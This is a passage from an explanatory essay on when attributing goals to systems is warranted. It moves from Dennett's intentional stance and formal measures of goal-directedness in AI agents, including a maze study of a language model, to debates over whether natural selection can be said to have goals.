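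Bennett wanted the condition to exclude thermostats, which Dennett was happy to treat as very simple intentional systems. A thermostat does nothing but close a switch when it is too cold. Dennett agreed that this gives us little reason to credit it with beliefs about heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But he imagined gradually giving it more abilities, such as eyes to notice people shivering, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the means to buy fuel and check the draught-proofing. As it gains more ways to learn about the room and act on it, it becomes harder to describe as anything but a system for keeping that room warm, though there is no obvious step at which it starts to have a goal.

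Dennett made a similar point in his reply to Bennett. One theorist may regard a concept as unifying while another dismisses it as "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", where tropisms are automatic reactions. If we say that an animal wants food, a sceptic can instead list each reaction we have observed, such as running when it smells one thing and climbing when it sees another, and both descriptions fit the observations.

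The reply is correct about behaviour we have already seen, because a long enough list can always match it. But Bennett also asked what would happen if the animal met a new kind of clue and could get the food only by digging. Someone who thinks the animal wants food has some reason to expect it to dig, at least if it can learn or if evolution has equipped its species to find food in many ways. The list has no entry for digging until the sceptic adds one afterwards, and it gets longer with each such discovery, like the list of wrong dots in a noisy frame.

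### When an attribution is warranted

The lectern and the list of reactions suggest a standard for the cases that follow. Attributing a goal to a system is warranted when it predicts how the system will respond to changed circumstances better than a rival description that is no more complex. The predictions have to be new because we could otherwise choose a goal to fit behaviour we have already seen, as with the lectern. They have to concern changed circumstances because a goal and a fixed routine may otherwise look the same, as with the mouse and the bar. We have to limit the rival's complexity because a complete record would match any behaviour, just as the dot-by-dot description matches any frame. Any codebook we need to apply the goal counts towards the goal's complexity for the same reason.

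In one of Dennett's examples, a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window and a crowd gathers. If people come because they want a free meal and believe the sign offers one, changing the typeface should make little difference, but the sign should attract fewer people in Tokyo than in New York, where more people can read English. A description of the sign's shape and the movements of people's legs would give us no reason to expect either result.

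By this standard, the simple thermostat doesn't qualify. Suppose somebody puts a warm lamp beside it in a cold room. If it wanted the room to be warm, we might expect it to turn on the heating, but it leaves the heating off. We can still attribute the goal if we add that the lamp has given the thermostat a false belief, but this longer description predicts exactly what "the switch closes when the sensor is cold" predicts. The improved thermostat could detect people shivering and turn on the heating despite the lamp, or order fuel when the tank ran low. A description that didn't mention the goal would need a separate rule for each response. How many such successes it takes to favour attributing the goal is partly a statistical question, and researchers have developed tests for it.

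## Measuring whether a goal attribution predicts behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They sorted descriptions of a system into two families. A device description specifies directly how the system responds to each input. In an agent description, the system has a goal and usually does whatever best achieves it. An observer records the system's behaviour and works out which family predicted it better.

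A falling stone is better described as a device than as something with a goal. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already do. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while describing the network as a device means listing an enormous number of numerical weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

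### Agents and devices in a grid

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent ÷ probability if it is a device)

Orseau and colleagues started with even odds between the families of hypotheses and took a weighted average over the many hypotheses within each family. Ideally, a device that takes *n* bits to describe would get a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, so long lists of special rules would get little weight. No computer can do that calculation in full, so the experiments used much smaller families.

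The experimenters steered a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations and more than 10<sup>14</sup> possible sets of rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and it sometimes made mistakes. The table shows each family's misfit, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the moves. Lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

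| Route | Device misfit | Agent misfit | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same route (agents may not switch goals) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
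| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The straight run favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The 66-step route still looks like an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach with any simple set of reactions. When the triangle followed the walls, the device family was strongly favoured, with the rule "turn right at a wall". But the four goals did not include "it wants to avoid walls", so the experiment never compared the rule with its most obvious alternative.

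The method gave the random route a 92% probability of coming from a device. The hypothesis that every move was a fair four-way choice would have had a misfit of 138.6, lower than either family's. The calculation assumes that one of the two families is right, so the 92% means only that the device family fit less badly than the other. The results show that the method can work on a few hand-made routes in one toy world. Orseau and colleagues left for later research the question of whether its output matches human judgements.

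### Why the food has to move

In a simple example, a system on a track makes twelve moves, each to the east or the west, and every move takes it towards some food. An experimenter shifts the food to the other end after the third, sixth and ninth moves. If the system moves at random, the probability of this result is 2<sup>−12</sup>, or 1 in 4,096. If its goal is to reach the food and it makes a mistake 5% of the time, the probability is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.54, which is about 2,200 times higher. An observer who began with odds of 100 to 1 against this goal should now put them at about 22 to 1 in favour.

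If the food had stayed at the east end, the comparison with random motion would have come out the same, but it would have been much weaker evidence for the goal attribution. The rule "it always goes east", with the same error rate, would also have given the moves a probability of 0.54, and it is simpler because it doesn't mention food. When the food moves, that rule gets six of the twelve moves wrong, so the goal attribution gives the moves a probability 19<sup>6</sup> (about 47 million) times higher than the rule does.

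A system that turns towards the stronger smell would make the same twelve moves, so moving the food doesn't rule out that explanation. To test it, the experimenter could put up a barrier so that the only route to the food begins with four steps away from it. A smell-follower with a 5% error rate would take those four steps about 6 times in a million, while a system with the same error rate that wants the food and can see the way round would take them about 81% of the time.

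Such interventions have limits too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. The assumptions don't hold for mice either. A mouse that stays at the barrier may not want the food, or may not have noticed the way round.

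### How far a goal beats chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal instead of sorting systems into two kinds. They called their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

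1. Draw a causal model. Here the cheese's position affects the mouse's movement, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
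4. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that a prediction gives to what the mouse does. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random gets zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

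MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on the measure for an outcome it cannot affect. They also tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

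MEG compares a goal's predictions only with chance, so it cannot show on its own that attributing the goal is warranted. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex gets the same score, 0.69, as one that wants the cheese. MEG also cannot distinguish an end from a means. If a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome.

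The score also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score if its own actions are counted as its goal, but that goal only restates what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They add that a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions only because it coincides with the real one there, and suggest that interventions could distinguish the two goals.

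### Whether some goal always fits

Other researchers, taking what they call an "as-if" approach, ask whether we can consistently describe a system as an agent at all, without comparing that description with a rival. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, considered machines whose internal workings we already know. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information.) An interpretation assigns beliefs to each internal state of the machine. It is consistent if those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the machine receives an input, and if the machine's outputs are the best actions given its beliefs and some goal. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a machine could meet both conditions even if its beliefs described a world quite unlike the one it is in.

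*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only outward behaviour and allows every combination of a goal and a believed environment. It shows that every system fits at least one combination. If a system acts at random, we can give it a goal that its actions don't affect. If it is deterministic, we can say it believes that any other action would make success impossible. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system's behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal if and only if the system is deterministic.

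This result generalises Dennett's lectern example. McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because it means that behaving optimally for some goal is not unique to agents. But it does little to undermine a comparison that takes complexity into account, because the goal that always fits has to specify everything the system does, which makes it no simpler than a list of that behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better, and they doubt that the one that always fits would ever be useful.

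A similar problem affects *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes to assess AI systems with a model that represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as preferred observations. The agent in such a model is always rational, so any surprising behaviour must come from a mistaken belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption. That is true of a system designed to work this way. With any other system, an analyst who can adjust all three after every surprise never has to give up the attribution, so she needs to settle them before the test.

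### Evidence from inside the system

Looking inside a system can limit this freedom. It can also reveal differences that don't show in behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that systems that behave alike may have very different mechanisms.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) defined a score for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. The score compares how likely a policy is to result from pursuing a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to result from choosing actions at random. To estimate it, they generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state.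 Policies the classifier rated as goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. One version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in the worked answers, and another from a single random token in each. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity could distinguish the two, even on a different set of problems. But Xu and Rivera only assumed, by analogy with rewards that come rarely, that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, so the classifier may have detected some other effect of the training.

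Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They had it find its way through text mazes one step at a time. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change how well the model did, which is evidence against a fixed habit such as "go right, then down". When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The goal of reaching the exit doesn't predict this. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

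They then used the model's internal activity to reconstruct its picture of each maze, and got roughly 70% of the squares right. When the model made a wrong move in the real maze, that move was the best one in the reconstructed maze 58% of the time on average. This is better evidence than we had for the thermostat beside the lamp, because the researchers had a separate way of finding out what the model believed, while we added the thermostat's false belief only so that we could keep attributing the goal to it.

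The evidence is still weak. Some wrong moves would match the reconstructed maze by chance, and overall the real maze usually predicted the model's moves better. Changing the activity in a single layer had no effect on the model's choices. The researchers had to change every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the reconstructed maze guides what the model does.

The Functional Intentionality Test uses a scoring scheme that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it rates AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The purpose score runs from 0, for a system that only reacts, to 4, for one that directs itself across different contexts. It depends partly on whether the system keeps its goal when somebody tries to divert it, which is a useful check on how the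 system behaves when circumstances change. But a high rating doesn't show that attributing a goal predicts the behaviour better than a simpler description would.

### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every measure needs a formal model of the agent, its goal and its environment.
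2. Behaviour doesn't settle which goal to put in the model. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry.
3. Behaviour doesn't always distinguish having no goal from having no way to pursue one. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may move just like one that is wandering.
4. Real agents respond to one another, and a model that includes this soon becomes too big to compute.
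5. Looking inside doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal.
6. A score therefore tells us how well a chosen model fits the system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself.

We can settle much of the uncertainty about which goal to attribute by changing the circumstances. For example, we can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first and see whether it still runs. Some possible goals will remain, but we don't need to choose between them if the choice makes no difference in any situation we care about. The maze without cheese is also less of a problem than it seems, because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there isn't one, and an experimenter can always add cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves mention a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what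 an agent is able to do, and then how fully it uses that ability.

The difficulty of modelling several agents is a serious practical limit, but it has no bearing on objectivity, since a quantity can be objective even if it is impractical to compute. To support their point about mechanisms, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance. They concede that the type of classifier might be to blame. One way of looking for goals therefore failed, but other methods may do better.

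They are right that a score depends on the chosen model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a similar view and borrows the term "reference frame" from physics. A seated passenger is motionless relative to the train and moving fast relative to the track, and both descriptions are objective once we name the frame. The comparison makes measures of agency look slightly more rigorous than they are, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames and these measures have no comparable rules.

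Even so, a measure that depends on a model can be useful. In the food example, an observer who started at a million to one against the goal would still think it unlikely after twelve correct moves, at about 450 to 1 against. After twelve more, she would favour it by about 5 to 1. Enough evidence can overcome disagreement about the starting odds, but not about which hypotheses to consider. The triangle that changed balloons looked like an agent or a device depending on whether the hypotheses included agents that could switch goals. Researchers should therefore name the candidate goals and the rival descriptions in advance, and check whether another reasonable choice would reverse the result. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

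### Systems with many parts

Before we can test a goal attribution, we have to decide what belongs to the system. Orseau and colleagues assumed a clearly identified system, and Biehl and Virgo took the machine's boundary as given. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that two reasonable choices of causal variables can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an agent is present.

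A goal may also predict what a whole system does without applying to any of its parts, so low scores for all the parts don't imply a low score for the whole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony, where the goal of building a mound could be highly predictive of the colony's behaviour even if it would be unreasonable to attribute that goal to a single termite.

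*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that earlier measures, including MEG, don't formally deal with collectives whose members have different actions, information and incentives. Suppose two mice run towards the same piece of cheese. They may be rivals or a pair with a shared goal, and both descriptions predict that they will run. An experimenter could add a gate that one mouse has to hold open while the other goes through, so the mouse at the gate gets no cheese. A pair whose goal is for either mouse to get the cheese should use the gate, but we wouldn't expect a rival to hold it open.

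The freedom to choose a boundary also makes it easy to find goals that aren't there. Suppose a hundred ants each go left or right at random, with food on the left. If we draw a boundary around the ants that went left, "this group wants the food" fits all of them. But specifying which ants are in the group takes 100 bits, the same number as recording which way each ant went, so attributing the goal doesn't shorten the description. If the experimenter then moves the food to the right, about half the group will go left, away from it. The boundary "all the ants from this nest" takes far fewer bits to specify, and she can choose it before she moves the food.

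## Whether natural selection itself has goals

To say that a cactus grew spines because it wanted to keep herbivores away is to treat the cactus as an agent, while to say that Mother Nature gave it spines for protection is to treat natural selection as one. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that we should judge these two claims separately. He said in a Big Biology podcast interview, *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, that treating organisms as agents can be scientifically useful, but that treating selection as an agent generally misleads people. Darwin had described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world, and had told readers not to worry about the metaphor. Okasha thinks this was too casual, because many early readers did not understand that selection has no foresight and is not moving toward any goal.

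### Unity of purpose

Female rats sometimes kill their malformed pups. A biologist may explain that the mother knows these pups won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that this explains why the habit evolved and makes no claim about what the rat is thinking. The biologist has described the function of the killing as the rat's own goal.

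She could have just stated the function, so it is not obvious what talking about goals adds. Okasha answers that a function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole animal. Describing the rat as wanting something therefore assumes that its traits all evolved because they contributed to one goal, the rat's fitness (roughly, its success in leaving descendants). He calls this shared goal "unity of purpose", and an animal's traits sometimes lack it.

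In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have genes on their X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer working sperm than other males, all of which carry the X chromosome with the destructive genes. If we assume that the male's goal is to leave as many offspring as possible, we can predict how he courts, but we will be wrong about his sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant gains nothing from this, but the fluke has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. If we assume that the ant's goal is to survive, we can predict how it looks for food, but not that it will climb the grass.

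In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that conflicts between genes are so common that hardly any organism would strictly meet Okasha's condition. Okasha accepts that unity comes in degrees, but Wilson argues that the condition then doesn't tell us when to attribute goals to an organism's genes instead of to the organism. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria pass only from mother to offspring, so pollen does nothing to spread these genes, and Okasha says that male sterility is the genes' goal. Wilson replies that we could just as well say the plant tolerates the sterility.

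These two descriptions differ in what they predict. Saying that the plant tolerates sterility gives us no reason to expect sterility rather than anything else it might tolerate. Looking at how the genes spread leads us to expect that the genes for sterility will be mostly in the mitochondria, and that genes in the nucleus, which do travel in pollen, will evolve ways of restoring pollen production. Wilson is right, however, that unity of purpose doesn't settle the choice by itself.

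Even an animal with perfect unity of purpose may not pursue its evolved goal in new circumstances. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the day. Okasha thinks this probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators, but their main cue is light. If an experimenter shone a lamp into a tank without predators, we should expect the plankton to still move to where the light is at its usual level. Their evolved goal of avoiding predators is more useful for predicting which lakes the habit evolved in.

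The biologist Gardner (2019) defends talk of agents because people find logical problems much easier when they involve agents with goals. Biologists who think this way are therefore more likely to notice interesting patterns than those who consider only gene frequencies. This is a good reason to use the idea when looking for hypotheses, but it concerns how people reason, so each hypothesis still needs testing.

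### Whether adaptations and actions have one kind of explanation

Dennett made a stronger claim than Okasha. He held that explaining an adaptation and explaining an action are the same kind of explanation, because in both cases we ask what would have been a good thing to do in the circumstances. In 1993 he defended this view against the philosophers Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett. Dennett summarised Ringen as thinking that biologists could establish what selection had favoured a trait for without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. He summarised Bennett, who proposed the unity condition, as thinking that we could establish what an animal had in mind without assuming anything about its evolution.

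Ringen's case against treating selection as purposeful went roughly as follows:

1. If a system has a purpose, we can use the purpose to predict how it will respond to new circumstances.
2. Selection can only sort the variants that random mutation happens to supply.
3. So there is no guarantee that a population will respond to new circumstances in a way that suits them.

Ringen told Dennett to choose between the neo-Darwinian view that purposes in nature are illusory or reduce to the mechanism of selection, and the view that they are real and irreducible. Ringen attributed the second view to Bennett.

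Dennett accepted what Ringen said about selection, but rejected the choice. He argued that no system, including a person, always responds appropriately. A perfectly purposeful system is an ideal, like a frictionless bearing, and real systems only approximate it. Some engineers are so set in their habits that they miss the obvious solution, while others have brilliant insights. Dennett thought selection differed from an engineer only in degree and in working over a vastly longer time.

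He was probably right that there is no sharp line, but the difference in degree matters a lot for prediction. An engineer who learns that a pump leaks starts thinking of ways to stop leaks, whereas an environmental problem doesn't generally make helpful mutations more likely. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in every hundred million births. In a population of ten billion bacteria, it will occur about a hundred times per generation. In a population of ten thousand snails, it will occur about once in ten thousand generations, and a parasite might wipe out the snails long before then. "Nature will find a way" is therefore a much better prediction for the bacteria than for the snails. We need the mutation rate and the population size to tell the two cases apart, and once we have those, the idea that nature is looking for a way doesn't improve our prediction.

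Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, groups Dennett with those who think the language of purpose is useful in biology but not strictly true. Dennett's reply to Ringen suggests he would have resisted this classification, since he thought human purposes were also approximations to an ideal. But even if he is right about human purposes, selection might approximate the ideal too poorly for the intentional stance to be worth taking.

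### The beliefs of Mother Nature

von Bülow tried to work out what Mother Nature would have to believe and want if she were an agent. Her desire would be for the members of a population to reproduce as successfully as possible. She would believe that good eyesight helps animals that live in the open, and that it is a waste of resources for those in dark caves. She would therefore want good eyes in one population and rudimentary eyes in the other.

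Beliefs help us predict what people do because beliefs can be false. If a driver mistakes the clutch for the brake, we have to know about his mistake to predict that the car won't stop. Mother Nature could make a mistake only if luck repeatedly favoured the worse variant, for example if lightning kept killing the animals with the best eyesight. This could happen among a handful of animals, but von Bülow thinks it is astronomically unlikely among large numbers over many generations. Mother Nature's settled beliefs would therefore always match the facts, so we could leave them out and reason from the facts directly.

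He dismisses luck too quickly, since a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance to every member of a small population. Calling this a false belief wouldn't help defend the intentional stance. To estimate how often it happens, we need to know the population's size and how harmful the variant is, and adding that Mother Nature was mistaken doesn't improve the estimate.

It is also unclear what Mother Nature would want. Selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and it is hard to think of a single goal that would explain both. Someone could give her a separate goal for each population, as von Bülow does for the sake of argument, but then she is no longer one agent with a plan for nature as a whole.

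He also doubts that the design stance applies to selection. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole, because the two parts had to work together. We can't make inferences like this about the parts of natural selection, because nobody designed them to fit. Nor does selection have a function just because it produces well-adapted organisms, since by that standard anything with a regular effect would have one.

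He proposes a "selection stance" instead, in which we treat a process as a filter that, in the long run, increases some quality in whatever passes through it. This requires neither an agent nor a well-designed machine, and it also applies to the way immune systems multiply effective antibodies and to computer programs that evolve solutions to a problem. We still need to know which traits help an animal, and sometimes we need the intentional stance to find out. For example, a bird's broken-wing display works only if the predator thinks it can catch the bird, but here we attribute a belief to the predator, not to natural selection.

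Dennett may have had another motive for talking about Mother Nature. In 1987 he argued that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, which he called "a blind and unrepresenting source" of our powers of representation. Von Bülow agrees that the source is blind but sees no reason to call it an intentional system. He asks who designed Mother Nature, if whatever designs an intentional system has to be one itself. Ruth Millikan avoids this problem in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* by treating the design stance as more basic than the intentional stance, whereas Dennett treated the intentional stance as more basic. On her view, attributions of belief and desire are guesses about what natural design has produced, so design can be the more basic notion without requiring a designer.

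von Bülow admits that his arguments are persuasive rather than compelling. They are strongest against the beliefs, which never improve a prediction. A defender of Mother Nature could still give up the beliefs and keep the goal, by saying that selection aims at the fittest possible organisms.

### Sickle-cell anaemia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned in 2009 that thinking of evolution in terms of agents is "something of a trap". *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) reports that Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith had given no examples of biologists misled by such thinking. Sickle-cell anaemia at least shows how thinking of selection as a designer who keeps the best variants and throws out the rest could lead to a wrong prediction.

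Suppose that in a region with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant, which protects them from malaria, have a fitness of 1. People with no copies have a fitness of 0.85 because malaria kills some of them, and people with two copies have a fitness of 0.1 because they have sickle-cell disease.

When the variant is rare, nearly everyone who has it has just one copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies, and this slows its spread. It stops spreading when it does exactly as well on average as the ordinary version of the gene. If *q* is the variant's frequency and people choose partners without regard to this gene, that happens when

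0.85(1 − *q*) + *q* = (1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*

The left side is the average fitness of the ordinary version, which is paired with another ordinary copy in a fraction 1 − *q* of cases and with the sickle-cell variant in the rest. The right side is the variant's average fitness, calculated the same way. The solution is *q* = 0.15/(0.15 + 0.9), or about 0.14.

| Copies of the variant | Fitness | Share of births |
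|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 73.5% |
| One | 1 | 24.5% |
| Two | 0.1 | 2.0% |

About 2% of babies in every generation are therefore born with the disease. Selection keeps that share stable by returning the variant's frequency to 14% when chance moves it up or down.

A designer who wanted the fittest possible people would give everyone exactly one copy. Selection can't maintain this, because when two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and a quarter inherit none. An engineer might avoid this by putting both versions of the gene on the same chromosome, so that every child inherited both. Selection could not plan such an arrangement, though it could spread one that arose by mutation.

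We could say instead that Mother Nature wants the highest average fitness that the rules of inheritance allow. That goal predicts the right frequency here, since average fitness is 0.85 without the variant and peaks at about 0.87 when the variant's frequency is one in seven. But to work this out, we need the same fitnesses and rules of inheritance that gave us the frequency directly, so attributing the goal doesn't save any work.

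Selection can also make gene frequencies cycle forever, even when no other force is at work, as Okasha pointed out in the podcast interview. If type A outbreeds type B, B outbreeds C, and C outbreeds A, each type may become common and then give way to another, without the population ever settling in a state that we could call the goal.

The direct calculation is also more informative when circumstances change. If malaria disappeared and people with no copies became as fit as those with one, selection would start to remove the variant. A designer who had kept it only to protect against malaria would presumably remove it too, but we can't work out from this how long the removal would take. With the fitnesses above, the variant's frequency would take a little over a hundred generations to fall to 1%, because as the variant becomes rare, few people have the two copies that expose it to selection.

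These results are also awkward for von Bülow's selection stance. It assumes that selection makes progress towards some quality, but whether the sickle-cell variant is an advantage depends on how common it already is. The selection stance is a good guide when one variant is better than the rest whatever their frequencies. In more complicated cases, we have to calculate what happens to the genes.

### Gould and Lewontin against adaptationism

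Adaptationism, as its critics use the word, is the practice of assuming that almost every trait of an organism is an adaptation and looking for what it is good for. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked it in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the dome rests on round arches, leaving tapering triangular spaces between them that Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. According to Gould and Lewontin, these spaces were a by-product of putting a dome on arches. Artists then fitted mosaics into them so well that a visitor might think the architect had created the spaces to hold the mosaics.

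Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits of organisms might be by-products, or the result of chance or of limits on how an embryo can develop. They accused adaptationists of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a benefit for each one. When the evidence went against one benefit, they said, adaptationists would suggest another and rarely consider that there might be none. They compared this with Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks we have noses so that we can wear spectacles.

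Dennett's 1983 paper on animal behaviour defended the "Panglossian paradigm", in which biologists assume that organisms are well designed. He thought they assume this for the same reason that we assume rationality when we take the intentional stance. Both assumptions are idealisations that produce hypotheses we can test and correct. A palaeontologist who reconstructs an animal from a single bone has to assume that its parts worked well together. To show that a trait is a by-product, a biologist has to compare that explanation with ones based on benefits the trait might have had.

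This is a good defence of adaptationism as a method, but it doesn't show that most traits are adaptations, let alone the best possible ones. Dennett himself agreed with Lewontin that there is "no theoretical principle that assures optimization as a consequence of selection". Okasha similarly wrote in his book that adaptationism needs justification "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". Biologists therefore have to make the case one trait at a time. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about replacement stories is still a useful warning, because a biologist who can always suggest another benefit is like someone who keeps adjusting what they say a lectern wants. She can avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would count against the trait having any benefit.

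### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on "selection for"

Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argued that natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do, even when those traits are useful. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To explain a trait by natural selection, we have to say that there was selection for that trait, and not for another trait that came along with it.
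2. Some traits always occur together. Every heart that pumped blood also made a thumping sound.
3. When two traits always occur together, the same animals survive whichever trait selection was for, so the record of survivors can't tell us which it was.
4. The difference lies in what would have happened if the traits had come apart. Only two things could make a process sensitive to that: a mind, which can think of one trait without the other, or a law of nature that connects one of the traits to success.
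5. Natural selection has no mind.
6. There are no laws about which traits succeed, because a trait that helps in one place may do harm in another.
7. So there is no fact about which trait selection was for, and the explanation fails.

Fodor was an atheist and wasn't trying to bring back a creator. He wrote in 2007, "I see nothing much to choose between God and Mother Nature," in a passage that Williams (2007), a blogger critical of Darwinism, quotes with approval. Fodor complained that biologists claim to have got rid of both but still rely on distinctions that only a mind could make.

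The reply *Fodor's Folly* defends natural selection as a metaphor that Darwin drew from animal breeding. This doesn't answer the argument, because breeders have minds and can select dogs for friendliness even if every friendly dog in the litter also has floppy ears.

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in 1984 that provides a better answer. It is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. Balls of the same size are all the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls fell through due to their size and not their colour.

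The toy is a counterexample to premise 4 as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini use it. It has no mind, and there is no law of nature that small balls succeed, since a different toy might keep the large ones. Ordinary physics and the size of the holes are enough to make size matter and color irrelevant. We can check this by painting a small ball red, which will still fall through, or a large one green, which still won't. The same kind of test works for hearts. Some implanted pumps keep patients alive by moving blood in a steady stream without a beat, whereas a device that only thumped would not keep them alive.

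Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right that no general law predicts which traits will succeed. Biologists have to work out the causes separately for each trait and environment, and the evidence they need may be lost. Dennett acknowledged in 1993 that identifying what selection was for poses practical difficulties. But even if the evidence is lost, one trait may still have done more than the other to help its bearers survive.

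The choice between two descriptions of what selection was for is sometimes partly a matter of convention. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were usually flies. We could say that selection was for catching flies or for snapping at such things. Both descriptions pick out parts of the same causal chain, since the snapping caught flies and the flies fed the frog. Okasha notes that biologists have some freedom in which link of such a chain they call the function. This freedom doesn't extend to effects that made no difference to selection, such as the sound of a heart.

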